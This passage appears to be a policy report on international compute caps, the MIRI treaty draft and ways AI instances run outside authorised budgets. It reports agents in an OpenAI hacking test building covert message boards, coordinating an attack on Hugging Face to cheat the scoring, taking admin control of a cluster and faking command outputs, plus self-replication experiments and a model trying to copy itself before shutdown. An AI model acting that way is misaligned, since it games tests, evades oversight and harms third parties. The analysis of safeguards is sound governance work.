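Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of comprehensive agreement. In a verification-based agreement, members use guarantee processors to prove that they have followed agreed norms, but the chips don't prevent violations. If a member breaks a norm or stops providing proof, the others would retaliate, which would probably include abandoning the norms too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work and accept new rules only if all members, or a large fraction of them, have signed the rules.

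If Alder had a share of 48,000 accelerators and tried to run 60,000, a verification-based agreement would let the other members find out. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the extra 12,000 would not run.

The difference matters most when a member wants to leave. A member of a verification-based agreement can immediately use all its hardware for forbidden work, whereas a member of a ruleset-based agreement has to make new chips without the restrictions, which gives the others time to react. If Birch had 42,000 restricted accelerators and could make 1,000 unrestricted ones a month, it would need three and a half years to replace them all. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that members could choose to keep it that way.

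However, a ruleset can trap the members who obey it. Suppose Birch secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips. It can refuse to sign any change to the rules to keep its rivals bound. If the rules expire every three months and can't be renewed without Birch's signature, Birch could even shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules when the members can't agree on new ones. But all the members could then sign stricter rules while a few secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of their data centres. One possible remedy is to keep each member's signing key in a guarantee processor that won't sign two conflicting sets of rules.

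### Would members defect?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when two rival states would keep an agreement. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and both losing an AI race and catastrophe a value of 0. A state has no reason to defect if

w × (1 − d) × p < 1

where w is the value of winning the race, d is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and p is the chance that the first state to defect would win. They suggest that w might be 1.5 and d might be 10%. Defection then pays only if p is above about 74%. If the other side detects the defection quickly, p should stay much closer to 50%.

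The result depends heavily on w. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, defection is the better choice once p exceeds 56%. The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this makes agreements look more stable than they are. If losing had a value of 0.3, the original threshold would fall from 74% to 68%. Nobody knows the true values, so the model is more useful for showing what makes an agreement stable than for predicting whether one would last.

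A state that is already ahead may not want to join. With an 80% chance of winning and the same values for w and d, it would expect 1.08 from racing and only 1 from cooperating. It would cooperate if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions. One concession could be a larger share of the ceiling, which is an argument for unequal shares even if equal ones seem fairer.

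Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable if it dealt with the risks that led to it. Other members can respond as soon as they detect a defection, so the defector gains only a small lead. But if such an agreement broke down, every member would have a lot of unrestricted hardware ready for a race.

### Chips outside the scheme

Much hardware would remain outside either kind of agreement at first. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing data-centre chips, using manufacturers' records and any government registers. Inspectors would visit registered chips at random, and manufacturers could recall and retrofit some of them. Consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt, because gathering enough of them for a large cluster would attract attention.

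Even a good census couldn't prove that no government had a secret data centre, so intelligence agencies would have to look for secret sites. A state might also claim to have lost chips that it had moved to such a site. If chips need regularly renewed licences, the issuers can refuse to renew the licences of any chips reported lost, and an honest state should have no objection.

Aarne and Petrie think governing the most powerful systems is enough, because actors with more compute will stay ahead and can use their better AI for defence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only on their share of the total. Ten thousand hidden accelerators can run 200,000 instances whether the rest of the world has 100,000 accelerators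 or ten million. Those instances would matter less in a contest for military or economic power if rivals had far more, but they would be just as dangerous if they could design a pathogen that nobody could stop.

### Keeping the balance of power

A state that falls behind in AI may fear that it will never catch up, and may take drastic action while it still can. Aarne and Petrie discuss several guarantees that could make this less likely.

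States could cap the compute that goes into each model, but a state with more total compute could still run more research instances and improve its algorithms faster. A cap on all the data-centre compute in use would limit this advantage, and comes closest to a shared ceiling on instances. Good tracking of the chip supply would be enough for such a cap, so it wouldn't need flexHEGs. Even then, a state with more efficient algorithms could get more from the same compute.

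States could also share access to models, since flexHEG chips can protect a model's weights and safeguards. Petrie and colleagues describe how a leading developer could let another state run its model on that state's own chips. Under their arrangement, the developer could not withdraw access or watch how the other state used the model.

Finally, each bloc could have the power to disable much of the others' AI compute. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this veto regularly. Its purpose would be to give a lagging state enough leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology.

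All these guarantees would be a heavy burden on the leading state. It would rather promise not to threaten other states' sovereignty, for instance by agreeing not to develop technology that undermines their nuclear deterrents. Such a promise is hard to verify, and the lagging state would have little leverage left by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared.

### A treaty draft with numerical limits

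*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. It measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses.

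| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared and monitored facility |
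| Running existing models | Permitted under monitoring, with no numerical limit |

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could not easily carry out a banned run.

The draft therefore limits training but not the number of running instances, so a country could run as many instances of an existing model as its monitored hardware allowed. Its closest equivalent to a shared ceiling is an optional limit on how many AI chips the world produces each year. The draft doesn't divide that limit among countries, so they would have no shares to trade.

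Scher and colleagues put few limits on running AI models in their draft because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. They accept that if a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, both training and running models would need controls. A year later, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering. By the draft's reasoning, instances may now need a limit as well. The draft already restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable, but Scher and colleagues expect it to be much harder to check what existing models are working on than whether somebody is training a new one.

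Gains in training efficiency are the greatest threat to the compute limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cluster limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three to keep the same level of control. To keep the limit fixed, their draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips. This is a serious sacrifice, which they dislike but consider necessary.

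The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that administers the treaty. Every other country would be in Cedar's position, although the council could invite some to its discussions or admit them later.

The other countries' compliance would still matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the US and China both stopped but nobody else did, it might take a couple of years for others to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore want export controls on countries that stay out, and sanctions or stronger measures against anyone who openly breaks the rules.

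### Abuse and deadlock

A joint authority created to avoid concentrated power could concentrate it further. Under the MIRI draft, two governments acting together could have the power to disable chips remotely if they couldn't verify compliance. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also centralise only the functions they think must be central, and let the United States and China verify compliance independently. These measures help protect the two governments from each other, but they give everyone else much less protection against the two acting together.

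Aarne and Petrie's safeguards would protect more people. The agreement would cover only genuine threats to international security and would not put enforcement mechanisms in personal devices. In a verification-based agreement, chip owners could refuse an illegal request for proof. If chips needed licences, any one of several major states could issue them, so a government could shut down a critic's chips only if all the others also refused to license them. But the most permissive state would then set the ceiling, as it would under any rule that requires only one signature.

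Vetoes can also block urgent work. Suppose hackers are exploiting a flaw in hospital software, and Birch wants 5,000 more accelerators for agents that can repair it. Alder might veto the request because it suspects Birch has another use in mind, or because it wants something in return for its consent.

The MIRI draft would avoid some of these disputes, because Birch could run existing models without a vote. The technical body could also exempt safety tests, medical technology and other work it considered safe from the training limits, though either council member could veto an exemption. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits for 30 days without the council's prior approval. The draft doesn't restrict this power to tightening the limits, so the head could presumably use it to help a defensive project. Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive work would be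 enough in any case, because some attacks may take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that vetoes could apply to chips for AI research but not to those that run critical systems. This would keep a hospital's existing agents working, but wouldn't give Birch more compute for repairs. A reserve could provide that compute. Each member might draw up to 5% of the ceiling, or 6,000 accelerators, for one week without a vote, if it then showed the others what it had run. If Birch abused the reserve, the damage would be limited to a week's work.

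### The talks in late 2026

The United States and China had begun to talk by December 2026, but their announcements contained no shared limit on compute. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, though the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

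In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Before a summit in Shenzhen that month, he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported.

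After the summit, Bessent said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", which makes a treaty like MIRI's look very unlikely for now. But Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. An incident channel could be a small step of that kind.

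The AI companies' progress is less clear. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in an essay that humanity might lose control of superintelligence and, according to VOA, urged researchers to depart from the "default path". Company shares of a common compute ceiling were not part of his essay, as reported, or of Altman's idea of a coordinated pause or Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss.

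## Instances that run outside the authorised budget

Budgets, signatures and chip licences restrict only the instances that have to go through them. An AI agent, an employee, a thief or a self-copying AI system could each run instances outside the authorised budget, and different safeguards still work against each.

| Case | Budget deduction | Inventory checks | Licensed chips | Cloud-provider checks |
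|---|---|---|---|---|
| An authorised agent starts unapproved helpers on its owner's hardware | Works if the meter covers every route to the model | Work | Limit the total | Don't apply |
| Staff run unrecorded instances | Fails if staff bypass the controller | Work if another team does them | Limit the total | Apply only to rented machines |
| Someone runs stolen or open weights elsewhere | Fails | Fail | Work on chips that need a licence | Work on rented machines |
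| A system obtains compute and copies itself | Fails | May find the original but not the copies | Work on chips that need a licence | Work on rented machines but not hacked ones |

Suppose an agent has 200 units of compute and no right to create other instances, but it writes a program that opens ten extra contexts with its own access key. If the controller charges the agent for every use of the model, the extra contexts have to share its 200 units and the ceiling holds. An inventory check, which compares running processes with the register, would find ten that nobody approved. If the agent used another project's key, the ceiling would still hold, but the controller would charge the wrong project, and revoking the agent's branch would leave the extra contexts running.

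An employee with administrator access can bypass the controller, for instance by starting 500 instances on machines listed as under repair. Someone outside the employee's team then has to find out what is running, which is difficult even when nobody is hiding anything. By 23 July 2026, staff at OpenAI had reported shutting down every workload that used the model family behind the Hugging Face incident. On 29 July the company found another version from the same family and shut it down too.

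Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. It first searched about 141,000 records of runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It later discovered that it had missed some records and found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records.

Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads weights that a developer has published, can start instances on any suitable hardware. The developer's ledger and inventory don't cover those machines. A cloud provider could still ask who wants to rent 500 accelerators and why, and chips that require a licence could stop running without one. Neither safeguard would stop someone who owns a few older accelerators. People who run published weights on their own machines usually break no rule, so there is often nothing to enforce.

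A system that copies itself has to move its weights and find somewhere to run them. Large models are slow to move. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which would take almost 28 hours to send over a connection limited to ten megabytes a second. A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, would take less than 23 minutes. Once a copy runs on a hacked machine with ordinary chips, none of the safeguards in the table can stop it.

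### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI itself had started the instances that attacked Hugging Face. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended each to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents given those tasks looked for other ways to pass and found that a service supplying software packages to every agent could also carry messages.

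About 1,200 agents used the main message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional says that the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement compute, and that the model kept running on OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI's technical report is consistent with this but doesn't quite confirm it. It describes the theft of credentials, data and source code in detail and doesn't mention any copying of weights, but it doesn't expressly rule that out.

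It doesn't describe the agents starting new instances of a model either. METR attributes the growth of the message board to further batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July.

The agents used computers that nobody had assigned to them. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and used a machine rented by another organisation as a staging post. On 19 July, agents in later runs gained administrator control of a cluster at OpenAI and created a container (an isolated environment for running software) there. OpenAI removed six containers that agents had made. A container is not an instance of a model, but an agent with administrator control of a cluster might be able to start instances without asking the controller.

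Because the agents depended on OpenAI's compute, they stopped when their runs ended. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and the attack faded. METR suspects an outside process killed them but doesn't know which one.

### Why approving agents one at a time is not enough

OpenAI's precautions depended on separately launched agents acting separately. Once the agents could communicate, a limit on each one no longer limited what they did together. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then organised hundreds of others. Some agents persuaded others that had nearly exhausted their budgets to run experiments that might ruin those agents' own test results but would help the group.

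If 700 agents have 10 units of compute each, they can pool 7,000 units for a joint project. An approver who would have refused a 7,000-unit hacking project might have readily approved 700 separate tests of 10 units each.

Testing agents singly can also miss the danger. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board. A trial of 1,000 isolated agents would see nothing about 90% of the time. But among 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one starts a board is

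1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and the others only have to join. At Hugging Face they joined readily. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them took part.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, an unusually persistent model and messages from other agents. It has some evidence for this, since tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers' agents reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. In the example, a hundredfold reduction would lower the chance of a board from 95% to about 3%. But research tests often run without those protections, and a company may launch 30,000 agents many times a year.

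A licence for a batch of agents should specify which shared services they may write to and how many agents may share each one. If 30,000 agents all use one package service, a message board there can reach all of them. If each group of 50 has its own copy, a board can reach only 50 agents, but the company would have to maintain 600 copies. The signers should also consider what the whole batch could do if it pursued a single goal.

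Banning all communication would be safer but would make agents less useful. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and in those settings a model can start a small number of sub-agents. The company believes the improvised message boards grew out of this training. A recorded channel with limited membership would keep most of the benefit, as long as agents couldn't easily write anywhere else.

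### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves, usually by telling them to. In an early study, Fudan University researchers gave two open-weight models the software tools they needed. In ten trials, Meta's Llama model made a working copy 50% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen model 90% of the time, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. With so few trials, Qwen's nine successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

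RepliBench, a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into component tasks. In December 2025 AISI reported that average success on such tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60%. In its results for seven frontier models, the best five were consistently good at obtaining compute, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but they struggled to copy themselves onto that compute and keep their access to it.

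AISI doesn't claim that a model able to do each part of replication could carry out the whole process. If replication took five steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). With two independent attempts at each step, that would rise to about 42%, so a model that can keep trying is much more dangerous than its success rate on a single attempt suggests. But failed attempts on a real network may alert somebody.

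In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether AI models could both break into another computer and set up a working model there. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single prompt. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers stopped the experiment after three stages, while the last copy was still working.

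That model succeeded in 33% of attempts, and a larger Qwen model in 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%, but both were installing Qwen's weights instead of their own. Their results show that they could spread a model whose weights they already had, but not that either could first steal its own weights from Anthropic or OpenAI, which is probably much harder.

Anthropic's models had risen from 6% and OpenAI's from 0% within 12 months, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. But the machines they attacked were easier targets than real ones. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports a security expert's criticism that the test environments were much less secure than company networks.

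Copies spread only if each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. If every copy attacks three machines and succeeds 33% of the time, it makes about one new copy, and the number stays roughly constant. At 81%, it makes 2.43, and starting from one copy, the fifth generation has about 85. If better security cut the success rate to 5%, each copy would have to attack 20 machines to replace itself.

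An October 2026 study by Anthropic examined whether small models could spread without a data centre. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the study focused on household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which are often poorly secured. The models had to find vulnerable devices, copy themselves onto them and continue without human help. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the sequence. The open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, but only in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps.

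Anthropic did not show a small model spreading unaided through real households. Memory would be one obstacle, because even at half a byte per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes, more than a cheap TV box usually has. A copy might need to be much smaller or run very slowly. Anthropic expects such systems to spread slowly.

It also predicted that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. That is an extrapolation, and the simplified tests left out security steps that could be the hardest part.

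None of these tests can establish how often a model would copy itself without being told to. Futurism mentions an older version of ChatGPT that tried to copy itself to another drive in a simulation after learning that it was about to be shut down. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had internet access and considerable hacking ability for several days, but apparently didn't try to copy themselves. Hyperdimensional points out that doing so would have made sense if they had been trying to survive a shutdown. This is weak evidence that those models were mostly pursuing high test scores, and we can infer little from it about a model with a different goal.

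### Agents that pay their own way

A copy that rents its compute has to keep paying for it. The newsletter Hyperdimensional uses the term "self-sovereign", from Dawn Song and her co-authors, for agents that don't depend on any human owner. Such an agent would decide what to do, obtain and pay for its own compute, move between providers, and adapt its behaviour and tools as conditions changed. The newsletter's author thinks today's best systems may already have these abilities and regards self-sovereign agents as inevitable. The essay gives reasons to take the possibility seriously but doesn't show that such agents could support themselves for long.

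Suppose a copy needs one accelerator, which costs $48 a day to rent. If the copy earns $60 a day, it can save $12 a day and pay for another copy's first day after four days. If every copy does the same, one copy becomes 128 after four weeks. But if competition reduces earnings to $47 a day, a copy can't cover its rent. Hyperdimensional expects this kind of competition to push the price of ordinary online work down to subsistence level, and thinks some agents would turn to crime for better returns.

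Copies can run on hacked devices without rent, because the devices' owners pay for the electricity. This makes the household devices in Anthropic's study worrying even though each one can do very little. A cloud provider can demand a customer's identity and close an account, but nobody can do this for thousands of badly secured ovens and TV boxes. Better security on the devices would have to keep the copies out.

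People may also release a system deliberately, so it may not have to escape by itself. Hyperdimensional reports that its author has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sovereign agents. If they used published weights, they would not have to steal a model or get anyone's signature.

### Reconciling the records

An organisation can look for unauthorised instances on its own hardware by comparing independent records of the same activity, which is called reconciliation. Licences show how much compute people approved, and the register shows which instances should be running. Counters on the chips and the building's power meter show how much work the hardware did. If the hardware did more work than the licences and the register account for, the organisation treats the excess as unexplained activity.

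A hypothetical data centre has 1,000 accelerators, each drawing 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.2 kilowatts when idle, including cooling. The signed licences for one day cover 18,000 accelerator-hours. The register lists 15,000 instances running all day, which at 20 per accelerator should keep 750 accelerators busy. The centre should therefore use 19,200 kilowatt-hours that day, 18,000 for the busy accelerators and 1,200 for the idle ones, but the meter shows 20,400.

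| Record | Busy accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Licences | 18,000 |
| Registered instances | 18,000 |
| Chip counters | 19,200 |
| Power meter, after conversion | 19,500 |

An accelerator uses 0.8 kilowatts more when busy than when idle, so the extra 1,200 kilowatt-hours correspond to 1,500 accelerator-hours above what the licences allow.

Suppose the usage counters record 1,200 accelerator-hours that the authorised instances don't explain. That is 50 accelerators running for a day, enough for 1,000 instances at 20 per accelerator. If the maintenance team can show that it spent 900 of those hours testing repaired machines, the remaining 300 would still be enough to run 250 instances all day. The organisation should find out which machines did the remaining work and isolate them if nobody can explain it within a fixed time, such as a day.

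The meter also shows 300 hours more than the counters. The cause could be a hot day, a faulty counter or other equipment. It could also be ten accelerators missing from the asset list, since ten busy accelerators use the same 240 kilowatt-hours in a day. An inspector would have to visit the site to find the cause.

Measurement error can conceal small amounts of unauthorised activity. If the power meter is accurate to within 2%, the daily total could be off by up to 408 kilowatt-hours, or 510 accelerator-hours, which is enough to run about 425 unregistered instances all day. Daily totals can also conceal a short burst, such as 500 accelerators running 10,000 instances for one hour. Hourly comparisons would expose that burst because the power used would correspond to 1,250 busy accelerators in a building that has 1,000. Even a smaller jump from the expected 750 would be obvious. Comparing a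 month of records helps with random errors but not with a meter that always reads too low.

An operator could also hide 15,000 unregistered instances among the registered ones by halving the compute per instance, and only a count of the contexts would reveal them. A licensed project could use its compute for something other than its licensed purpose. Live Science describes an experimental agent, studied by researchers linked to Alibaba, that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. Mining would keep accelerators busy without producing tokens, so comparing busy hours with tokens might reveal it. That comparison would still miss misuse that produces tokens at the normal rate.

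The records also have to be kept where agents cannot alter them. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. These were small, fairly obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. These may be different records. A power meter that no agent can access would avoid this uncertainty.

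Reconciliation covers only measured hardware, so it can't find stolen weights in another building or chips that a state keeps outside a treaty.

It would probably have missed the Hugging Face incident as well. OpenAI had launched the agents, so they would have appeared in its register, and their compute use might have matched their budgets. Traffic records would have been more useful, because the agents put so much load on the package service that it failed on 4 July, four days before the main message board began. Comparing each agent's use of shared services with what its task required could have shown that the agents were doing something other than installing software.
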